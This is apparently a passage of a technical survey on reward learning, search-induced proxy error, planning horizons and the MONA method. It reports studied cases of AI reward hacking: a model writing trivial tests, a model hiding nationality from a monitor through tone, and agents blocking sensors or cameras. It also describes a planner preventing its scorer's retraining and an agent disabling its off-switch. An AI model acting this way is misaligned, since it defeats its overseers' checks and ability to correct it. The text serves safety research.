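*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward that explains a set of demonstrations. It needs an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(a)). Q(a) is the most total reward the person can earn by starting with that action, and β measures how consistently they choose the better one. Given two actions that differ by 1 in Q, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3.

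Learning from *comparisons* uses a similar formula. People watch two clips of behavior and pick the one they prefer. The program assumes that they choose the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. It then adjusts the reward until the recorded choices are as likely as possible. If people prefer a clip of a delivery to a clip of an idle cart 73 percent of the time, the program concludes that the delivery is worth 1 more.

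A program can also treat a written reward as evidence of what its designers want, and interpret it in light of the situations they had in mind.

### Search selects for errors

Suppose a planner draws 256 equally good plans, and the scorer's errors on them are independent and normally distributed around zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one the scorer overrates most. That plan's error averages about 2.8 standard deviations above zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, the three options are equally good and the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations.

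Choosing an overrated plan does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. If the plans' true scores vary as much as the errors do, the plan with the highest estimated score is rated about 4 error standard deviations above the average plan. Half of that is error, so the plan is actually about 2 error standard deviations better than average. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

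According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler treat the problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate toward the average and pulls noisier estimates further. If all the errors have the same spread, the chosen plan's estimated score falls but the ranking stays the same. If the spreads differ, the ranking can change. For example, if true scores have a spread of 1, a familiar plan that scores 1 above average with an error spread of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8, while an unfamiliar plan that scores 1.5 above average with an error spread of 2 shrinks to 0.3. Designers need to know these error spreads, which are hardest to estimate for unfamiliar plans.

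Longer plans accumulate more error. If each predicted step has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a 20-step plan has a total error with standard deviation 4.5σ, and the highest-scoring of 256 equally good plans is overrated by about 12.7σ. If the error is instead the same at every step within a plan, the overestimate is about 57σ. With H = 1, it is 2.8σ in both cases.

Scorers are usually more accurate on behavior that resembles their training data, so their average error can be low even when they are far off on behavior that is rare in that data. Suppose a scorer trained on the older controller's trips is exact about idling and the detour but overrates the cart's other two routes by 2. The controller took those routes so rarely that the average error on its trips is 0.04. If it had taken each of them once in 10,000 trips, the average error would be 0.0004. In both cases a planner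 with H = 7 blocks the sensor and earns −0.7 instead of 0.5, a loss of 1.2, even though the average error is a hundred times smaller in the second case. Collecting more trips from the same controller may not reveal the problem, since at the lower rate 10,000 more trips would have a 37 percent chance of including no blocked sensor.

### Corrections can come too late

While the agent works, designers can keep correcting the scorer by retraining it on people's judgments of what the agent has done. This suits an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent has to try a new strategy before adopting it. A planner can work out a whole strategy inside its model without trying any of it. If the scorer overrates that strategy, people may first see it when the planner carries it out, and retraining the scorer can't undo harm already done.

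The problem remains even if people judge perfectly, as long as it is impractical to have them judge every plan. A planner whose model includes the retraining of its scorer might also predict that the new scorer will lead to outcomes that the current one scores low. Plans that prevent the retraining would then score higher.

How serious this is depends on how scorers rate unfamiliar outcomes. They may generalize well enough that the outcomes they rate highest are still good, if not the best available. Designers could make the planner avoid outcomes far from the training data, since it is easier to recognize an outcome as unfamiliar than to judge its value. But the planner would then favor unfamiliar outcomes that the novelty detector fails to flag, and a penalty on everything new would rule out some useful plans. Dragan argued in 2024 that wrongly learned goals were doing little damage because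 models could not yet pursue them well in new situations. She expected the danger to grow as models became able to plan in such situations.

A short planning horizon gives people who are monitoring the agent more chances to intervene in a strategy that takes many steps, but no chance if the first step causes the harm.

### What each protection needs from the data

A cap requires a reward scale with a known zero and unit, which comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 to the reward of every state doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so the program cannot distinguish rewards of 0 and 1 from rewards of 10 and 11. A cap of 5 would leave the first pair unchanged but reduce both rewards in the second pair to 5.

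The unit of the learned reward depends on how consistently people choose. If one group prefers the delivery clip 73 percent of the time and another 95 percent, the program learns a reward difference of 1 from the first group and 2.9 from the second, although both may value a delivery equally. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that a wrong value of β, which represents this consistency, does not affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. However, it rescales the reward, which changes the effect of any fixed cap. Designers could set the cap relative to the scores of trips they know to be honest, but they would need a reliable set of such trips.

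A *cost budget* needs accurate estimates of harm. If the program learns the cost function too, plans whose harm it underestimates can fit the budget. Suppose 256 fast plans each break 0.3 vases on average, the budget is 0.1, and the harm estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. About six of the fast plans will appear to fit the budget. If the safe plans are slower, the planner picks one of these and causes three times the permitted harm on average.

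If the error spread is halved to 0.05, the chance that any of the 256 plans gets through is only about 0.8 percent. But a receding-horizon planner draws new plans at every step. If the errors are independent across steps, the chance that at least one bad plan gets through in 200 steps is about 80 percent.

The quantilizer's bound does not depend on the accuracy of the proxy, so it also holds for a learned scorer. But it limits harm only relative to the reference policy, which usually imitates people. The simplest way to build such a policy is behavior cloning, which trains a program to match people's actions one step at a time. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this generalizes poorly to states the demonstrations do not include. If the clone makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, 18 percent of 200-step episodes will contain at least one mistake, which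 can leave the clone in a state where it has no human example to follow. Designers therefore have to measure the rate of harm by running the clone rather than by counting human accidents.

To use the chi-squared bound, designers can estimate the spread of the scorer's errors by comparing its scores with new human judgments, but they need those judgments in unfamiliar states too.

### Wrong assumptions about people

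Skalse and Abate study what happens when an IRL program makes a slightly wrong assumption about the person it observes. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means they are close to unrelated.

Their result on small changes in behavior covers every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. However small the change, the program may infer a reward almost as far from the true one as the scale allows, because nearly opposite preferences can produce nearly identical behavior. For example, at β = 1, a person who values one action 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. Even with 40,000 observed choices, random variation in the observed share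 is as large as the 0.25-point gap between either percentage and 50. A wrong guess here loses only 0.01 in value, but the distance between the rewards is still large because it compares rankings and ignores how much is at stake.

The result on discount factors matters more for planners. If the person's discount factor differs at all from the one the program assumes, no guarantee below a distance of 0.5 is possible. The reason is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) (phi) to each state s and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. In an endless task with discount factor γ, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The person therefore behaves the same way with or without them, and the program cannot identify the true reward from that behavior.

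The additions no longer cancel under another discount factor. Suppose that Φ is 1,000 for one room and zero elsewhere, and that the person's γ is 0.9. The two rewards rank all policies identically at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.91 they differ by 10 for every step that ends in that room. Increasing Φ can make this difference arbitrarily large, so even a tiny mismatch in γ is enough to change the ranking.

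Cutting the sum off after H steps has a similar effect even when γ is right. The shaping terms then leave a bonus of γ^H·Φ(s), where s is the plan's final state. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, a plan that ends in the special room gets about 122 extra points. A terminal value computed exactly from the same reward removes this bonus, because shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s). A learned reward that is safe over an endless task can therefore mislead a planner that sums only H steps of it.

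Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for programs with a wrong model of how the world responds to actions. They conclude that designers should use IRL cautiously and examine the learned rewards. They also note that their distance is a strict test, and that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the worst cases, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too.

### Learning with a shorter horizon

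An IRL program can also use a discount factor γ below the person's own, both to infer the reward and to plan. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why this can help when demonstrations are scarce. It proves a bound on the loss with nearly the same two parts as the bound Jiang and colleagues proved for inaccurate models. In both bounds, the error from scarce data grows with the number of policies that could be optimal. Jiang and colleagues counted those policies across models of the world with the reward fixed, while this paper counts them across rewards with the world fixed.

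To raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 without increasing this error, the program needs at least 10,000 times as many demonstrated actions. The other part of the bound, the loss from planning with too small a discount factor, is the same as before. The paper proposes learning γ together with the reward, by testing which value of γ best predicts demonstrations held back from training. Its experiments on four tasks agreed with the theory.

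The effective-horizon bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that any error in γ rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, whereas the bound requires only that the best policy under both the learned reward and the learned γ performs well. Designers who learn a reward at γ = 0.9 and then give it to a planner with a much longer horizon lose the benefit of the bound.

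The bound also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. It covers errors from having too few demonstrations, which more data removes, but not errors from misinterpreting them.

### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who dislikes the taste and texture of vegetables may still pick them over ice cream, purely for health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a program that treats such a means as an end can produce the worst possible behavior.

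Their example has three states. In the *common state* the agent gets a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on and averages a reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is 0.97 when ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and averages −1.

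Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for the instrumental goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while going around the loop earns 1.03 because the agent spends most of its time in the common state. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays and gets the worst true result. Any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal has the same effect, so an error of 2 is enough when the real goal is worth 100.

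Comparisons can produce a much larger error. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the rewards they expect to follow, whereas the standard program is built on the assumption that they count only the rewards in the clip. Under their assumption, if each clip shows a single move and the data connect all the states, the program learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. In the example, the learned rewards are 0 for the common state, about 97 for the instrumental goal and 99 for the terminal goal. If the learned reward is instead a mixture of true reward and value, the agent gets stuck once value makes up slightly more than 2 percent of the mixture.

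These calculations concern long-run averages, but a receding-horizon planner can get stuck too. Under the proxy that gives 5 for the instrumental goal, a planner already there with H = 2 scores 5 + 100 = 105 for moving on and 10 for staying, so it moves on. With H = 3, moving on at once scores 105, but waiting one step first scores 5 + 5 + 100 = 110. The planner waits, replans and gets the same plan again, so it never reaches the goal even though every plan includes it. The shorter horizon works here only because the goal is one step away. If the goal were several steps away, it would be beyond the horizon of a planner with H = 2, which would stay and collect 5 per step.

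Capping the reward doesn't help, because the agent gets stuck repeatedly collecting a modest reward. A cap between 5 and 100 would only reduce the reward for the real goal. Limiting how often the agent visits each state is more useful. The best policy spends about 1 percent of its time at the instrumental goal. With that policy as the reference and a limit of ten times its rate, the agent can spend at most 10 percent of its time there.

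Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this example, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too narrow for real systems. They look for the same danger wherever people can seldom reach a highly rewarding state but can easily stay in one that leads to it. One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good sessions. An early step in the treatment is having the patient resist a compulsion for one minute. If the learned reward function gives reward for that step, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist can get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

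### Errors in a learned model of the world

A planner may learn its model of the world as well as its objective. A side-effect penalty is then only as accurate as the model, because the planner calculates it from predicted states. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will leave a vase intact, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation do not penalize the action for breaking it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes several ways this can happen. The model may wrongly rule out a side effect, in which case even an explicit instruction to protect the vase may fail. It may also have no variable for the vase, so nobody can express the instruction.

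Engineers who build a model by hand have to think about what it contains, and they usually write the goal at the same time. But someone who uses a learned model may not know which variables it contains, or how small an object must be to count as "small". An untrained user may expect the system to apply common sense.

Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models. A general-purpose model may include vases that the user never mentioned. The planner could then minimize the number of facts it changes, or avoid blocking other people's goals. In one of their examples, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model records which squares have oil on them, a planner can find a route that includes cleaning a few. However, researchers wrote that model by hand, so the example does not show that a program would learn the relevant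 variables. If the model lacks them, the planner can offer several plans and let the user choose. A user who knows about the vase can then reject the shortcut, but people can't always spare the effort.

A flawed model can also predict states that never occur in reality. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a simple shooting game in which a model draws a garbled picture of an exploding target. A reward function can be perfect for every real state and still give that picture any score. Talvitie runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward function to give each imagined state the reward that the game gave at that step. The error bound behind this method covers deterministic worlds and test runs whose actions do not depend on the current state. The method also requires someone to observe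 the true reward during those runs, which designers usually cannot do when the proxy is wrong.

### Planning with an uncertain objective

A program that settles on a single reward ignores the other rewards that fit the data. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps several candidates. It treats the written reward as evidence and infers which true rewards would have made the written one a sensible choice in the setting the designers had in mind. A risk-averse planner can then judge each plan by its worst score across the plausible candidates.

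Suppose the cart's designers wrote their reward for a room with no vase and no way to block the sensor. In that room, it would not have mattered whether they cared about vases, or whether they cared about real deliveries rather than counted ones, so the written reward is equally good evidence for all three candidates in the next table.

| Plan | Reward as written | Broken vase costs 2 | Only real deliveries count | Average | Worst case |
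|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.03 | −1.3 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block the sensor | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.63 | −0.7 |

A planner that maximizes the average still blocks the sensor. One that maximizes the worst case takes the detour when the horizon is 5 or more and idles when it is shorter.

This only works if a candidate close to the truth is on the list. If no candidate mentions vases, the planner ignores them. A list that is too long makes the planner too cautious. If another candidate subtracts 1 for dirtying a doormat on the detour, the detour's worst case falls to −0.5 and the cart idles. The worst-case rule also needs a common zero, which the table provides by giving idling a score of 0 in every column. If someone subtracted 10 from every score in the first column, every worst case would come from that column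 and the cart would block the sensor again. A program that learns its candidates from comparisons has to set this zero some other way.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that there may be no single true reward to find. They describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A person who confuses the switches will reward the robot for pressing the wrong one. No reward can both seem right to this person and lead the real robot to safety. The expectation behind the person's reward, that the robot should end up in the safe state, still applies in the real world even though the reward does not.

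Their method represents expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states. In the version they test, it must reach some states and never enter others, but it doesn't know which. It proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the task with the written reward in the *person's* model of the world.
2. List every state that no optimal plan visits, since the person might want the robot to avoid it. Also list every state that all optimal plans visit, since it might be a goal.
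3. Search the *robot's* model for a plan that avoids everything on the first list and reaches everything on the second.
4. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, update the lists and search again.

Suppose the cart's owner thinks that a cabinet blocks the shortcut. In the owner's model, no optimal plan crosses the square with the vase, so the cart treats that square as possibly forbidden and takes the detour, even though nobody has mentioned the vase. If the owner instead knows about the shortcut but forgot to penalize breaking the vase, the optimal plan in the owner's model crosses the square, and the method treats crossing it as acceptable to the owner.

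Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. It needed about 1 to 14 questions on average, and less than four minutes for the largest grids. The minimax-regret method of Zhang and colleagues solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A modified version of inverse reward design was much faster but violated about 1 to 6 expectations per problem on average. That comparison is weak evidence about the original method, because the modified version skipped the step of inferring which rewards are plausible.

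The guarantee that the resulting plan meets every expectation holds only if the robot knows the person's model of the world and how the person expects it to plan. The written reward must also lead to the right behavior in that model, and the answers to the questions must be correct. In addition, the method solves for the whole task at once. A short-horizon planner can check at each step that it is not about to enter a forbidden state, but it must look further ahead to ensure that it can still avoid such states later and eventually reach its goals.

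## Experiments with written objectives

In a simulation, researchers can write down both the proxy and the true objective. They can then measure exactly how much true reward an agent loses by maximizing the proxy, and change the horizon while keeping everything else the same. But they also design the environment and usually deliberately include a loophole, so they can learn little from the results about how often such loopholes occur elsewhere.

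### Training one step at a time

The most direct test of a short horizon uses a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents to maximize only the reward for their next action, and made up for the lost foresight with a second reward called approval. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest

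reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

while MONA favors the action with the highest

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to. Training the delivery cart on approval could still teach it the five-move detour, because the overseer can see why each move toward the door helps. It would give the cart no incentive to start the seven-move route to the sensor unless the first moves of that route also looked useful to the overseer.

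A theorem in the paper makes this precise using a diagram of which quantities influence which. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it is maximizing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they stop at the state the action produces, the action's immediate reward and the action's approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a hack that produces reward later. It can still gain by making a bad action look good, because approval is one of the rewards it maximizes.

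Farquhar and colleagues also prove that one-step training need not produce a weak agent. MONA finds a best policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward that the expert would earn. Both results concern performance on the reward given in the task, so they offer no protection if that reward is a faulty proxy.

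The first two experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps.

In the *test-writing* task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The model also earns reward for the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on the researchers' held-back tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

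In the *loan* task, the model first summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any reference to it. The model then accepts or rejects the application after reading only the summary. The reward is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances indicate the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always indicates it. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. It had learned to describe English applicants, for whom the right decision is always rejection, in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else in the applications, this model's reward fell sharply, while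 the MONA model's reward stayed about the same.

Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also trained the first step, so the experiments isolate the effect of the training horizon. The conditions were artificial, however. Farquhar and colleagues designed each task to contain a two-step hack, and in the test-writing task they told the model it was "a bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. They also tried a task in which two bidding agents could earn more by colluding across auctions, but ordinary training never settled on collusion, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

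Unlike the planning agents discussed so far, the language models in these experiments act without searching through plans. MONA limits how far ahead *training* looks when it credits an action, but the trained model can still behave coherently over many steps, just as a model trained to predict one word at a time can write a paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, not that the model will never carry one out.

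### Three outcomes as the horizon grows

Their third experiment does use an explicit planner. Camera Dropbox is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want it to push in one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for nearly twice the reward.

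The agent chooses its actions by value iteration. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, then works backward for M rounds, each time adding the best reward available one step earlier. This is equivalent to searching all M-step plans with a perfect model, so the planning horizon H equals M. The method is MONA at H = 1 and ordinary full-length optimization at H = 50.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed approval from a policy that pushes in exactly one box. They then added random noise to represent an overseer with poor foresight. Three kinds of behavior appeared as they lengthened the horizon:

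| Horizon | Typical behavior | Effect of noisier approval |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Fails to finish the task | This region grows |
| Intermediate | Pushes in one box, as intended | The agent needs a longer horizon to do this reliably |
| Too long | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Some horizons still avoid this, even with a lot of noise |

With perfect approval, the first region disappears and the agent behaves as intended at H = 1. An agent with no approval needs a longer horizon to finish the task, but at short horizons it tampers less than one with very noisy approval.

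The delivery cart goes through the same stages when the penalty for the vase is prompt. In both worlds, the length of the hack determines the longest safe horizon. Farquhar and colleagues checked this with translucent boxes, varying whether the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without tampering. A larger grid lengthened both the honest route and the hack. Designers of a real system would not know the length of its shortest hack, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it conservatively.

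The experiment shows what a short horizon achieves when the guidance is sound, but it can't show that an overseer could provide such guidance, because the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved correctly. In the cart example, a terminal value that correctly estimated the true objective had the same benefit. The paper's formula for intermediate horizons puts approval where a terminal value would go, adding it once after the rewards for the next M steps.

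The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks, and again ordinary training led to tampering and MONA did not. In one test they started MONA from a network that always tampered, and training replaced the tampering with the intended behavior. MONA therefore keeps an agent from stumbling on the hack and also stops reinforcing a hack that the agent already performs.

### Where approval comes from

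The protection depends on what the overseer's approval is based on. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy accept or reject the application, and used the result as approval instead of rating the summary itself. The agent still optimized only one step, but it again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The tone influenced the frozen copy's decision, so the approval now rewarded the first step for the later outcome.

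Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to become less safe the more it depends on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues prefer that the overseer rate how useful the action looks, given that the agent will continue the task. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, could lead the overseer to approve more good plans, but also more hacks. For example, traders might notice nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. At the far end, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and bases approval on the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The loan variant tests only one point on this range.

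Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test others. The paper's strongest numbers come from results the MONA team had released, so they confirm the published contrast but do not independently replicate it. In those data, the agent given ordinary training tampered in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

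Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval, equal to the predicted probability of intended behavior minus the predicted probability of hacking. None of the agents trained this way returned to frequent tampering, but the best of them behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. They trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of their episodes ended in failure. The hack requires pushing two boxes into the hole, so agents that could barely push in one had little opportunity to learn it. Heath attributes the result to too little training, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe in a competent agent. The method also needs examples of hacking to train the predictor of hacking, whereas MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognize the hack.

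### What a short training horizon leaves open

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing task, the model could skip the first half of the scheme and write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A large enough step can hide an entire hack, however short the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge and using other methods against single-step hacks.

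An agent can also start a long hack by accident, as the cart did when a charging point drew it toward the sensor. This rules out a general proof that a horizon of M steps excludes hacks longer than M. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate search for a hack, because few hacks are likely to have such a convenient start. They do not measure how often these accidents happen.

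Even the effect of a short horizon on performance is hard to predict. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the plan that looks best over two steps leads to a loss at the third. Still, a short horizon usually rules out some good strategies. The paper cites a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both because it can rule out such strategies and because the possible harm from those systems was limited.

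Designers could instead make the agent optimize less thoroughly at every range. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind strategy paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that this would reduce performance more than a short training horizon would, because weaker optimization restricts the agent everywhere, while a short horizon leaves its short-range performance intact. In the cart's room, a less thorough search might miss the detour as easily as the sensor route, whereas H = 6 excludes only the sensor route. This comparison is an argument, not an experimental result, and it favors the short horizon only if the useful plans are shorter than the harmful ones.

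### A planner that postponed its arrival

A short horizon can also cause failures itself. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found one in a planner for simulated robots. The planner is a neural network that drafts a plan of five blocks of five actions each. It predicts the plan's results with a learned model of the world, then revises the plan three times. It measures progress by the distance between the predicted state and an image of the goal in the model's internal representation.

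The original training objective scored this distance at the end of the fifth block. In use, the planner carried out the first block and planned again, which moved the deadline five more actions into the future. A plan that arrived at the last moment scored as well as one that arrived at once, so the planner kept approaching the goal and putting off its arrival. Bansal and colleagues call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They give two plans for a goal only one block away:

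| Plan | Distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone arrival | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.106 |
| Arrive and stay | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

Lower scores are better. The original objective gave the two plans equal scores. The corrected objective uses the planner's recorded training examples. If the robot in an example reached the goal after one block, the planner's score is the distance after one block plus half the average distance over the remaining blocks. The planner receives no deadline in use, so it must infer from the images how soon it can arrive.

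The fault showed up in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped object into position. Frequent replanning normally helps, but the planner succeeded in only 52 percent of 50 trials when it replanned after every block, compared with 88 percent when it carried out all five blocks before replanning. Allowing 200 actions instead of 50 made no difference.

A simple equation explains why extra time didn't help. Let D(n) be the distance to the goal after n replans. The measured distances roughly follow

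D(n+1) = c·D(n) + b

Here c is the fraction of the distance that remains after each replan, and b is a constant amount that each replan adds back. The distance stops changing when D(n+1) = D(n), so D = c·D + b, which gives D = b/(1 − c). With the original objective, c was 0.579 and b was 0.041, so the distance settled at 0.041/0.421, or about 0.097. With the corrected objective, c was 0.392 and b was 0.024, so it settled at 0.024/0.608, or about 0.039. The next table applies the two equations to the same starting distance.

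| Replans | Original objective | Corrected objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.040 |

Fifty actions allow ten replans. By then the original planner is within 0.002 of its limit, so quadrupling the time can hardly bring it closer. The corrected planner passes that limit after three replans. It succeeded in 94 percent of trials when it replanned after every block and in 88 percent when it carried out whole plans.

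In further tests, changing when the objective scores arrival was enough to fix the problem, and the extra term for staying at the goal made no measurable difference to success. The original objective also included a term for distance along the way, which partly masked the fault. When the researchers removed that term and scored only the final distance, success fell to 18 percent.

The planner also had a penalty for actions unlike those in its recorded data, a mild way of keeping it close to a reference policy. Removing this penalty from the original planner lowered its success rate only from 52 to 50 percent, although the share of unfamiliar actions rose from 19 to 65 percent. The penalty kept more of the actions familiar but did not prevent the delay, because a robot can postpone its arrival indefinitely with actions that each look ordinary.

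Because these comparisons use the same starting positions and goals, they give good evidence about the cause in this planner. The success rates are less certain. With 50 trials, one trial changes the rate by two percentage points, and the paper's headline figure of 98 percent is the best result from eleven sets of test problems, which averaged 94.5 percent. Bansal and colleagues also inferred the link between the model's internal distance and task success but did not measure it directly. A search planner using the cross-entropy method showed a similar gap, succeeding 34 percent of the time when it replanned after every block and 90 percent when it carried out whole plans, but the paper does not identify the cause there.

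### Side-effect penalties in simulated worlds

The best-known tests of side-effect penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and use grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues built small grids around the conveyor-belt problems described earlier. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation on similar grids. With random auxiliary rewards, their agent avoided irreversible damage and still completed its tasks. A version penalized only for losses of ability disabled its off-switch, as the theory predicts.

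In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With just one random auxiliary reward, the agent finished its tasks while avoiding many side effects. This reduced the concern that the method would need a large, carefully chosen set of auxiliary rewards.

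Small grids help find design errors because each one can isolate a single bad incentive, and a failure there shows that the penalty is flawed. Success is weaker evidence that the penalty works, because the researchers knew which incentives to test for. SafeLife uses procedurally generated worlds instead of individually designed ones. Its side effects are easy to count because the simulator records every cell, whereas in a real building someone would first have to decide which changes count as side effects.

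### More capable agents and faulty proxies

In their 2022 study classifying proxy errors, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also tested what happens when agents become more capable. They trained agents on faulty proxies in simulated traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar management and a video game, varying factors such as network size and length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

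In the traffic task that rewarded average speed instead of shorter commutes, a more capable agent learned to stop cars from joining the highway. Cars already on the highway then moved fast enough to raise the average, while the others waited on the ramp. Tests on weaker agents would have given little warning of this behavior.

The study varied general capability rather than the planning horizon, so it is closer to a test of harder search than of a longer H. It shows only that sudden drops can happen, because the researchers chose the proxies and another set might produce fewer drops or none.

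### Correlated proxies and closeness penalties

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, judges reward hacking against a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The strength of that correlation determines how far the agent can safely depart from the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, and let r be the correlation between them. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the chi-squared bound from the section on reference policies, reweighting states and actions can raise the average error by at most √(1 − r²)·√χ². Subtracting this from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives

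true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how differently the new policy and the base policy distribute their visits over states and actions. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4, the guarantee falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

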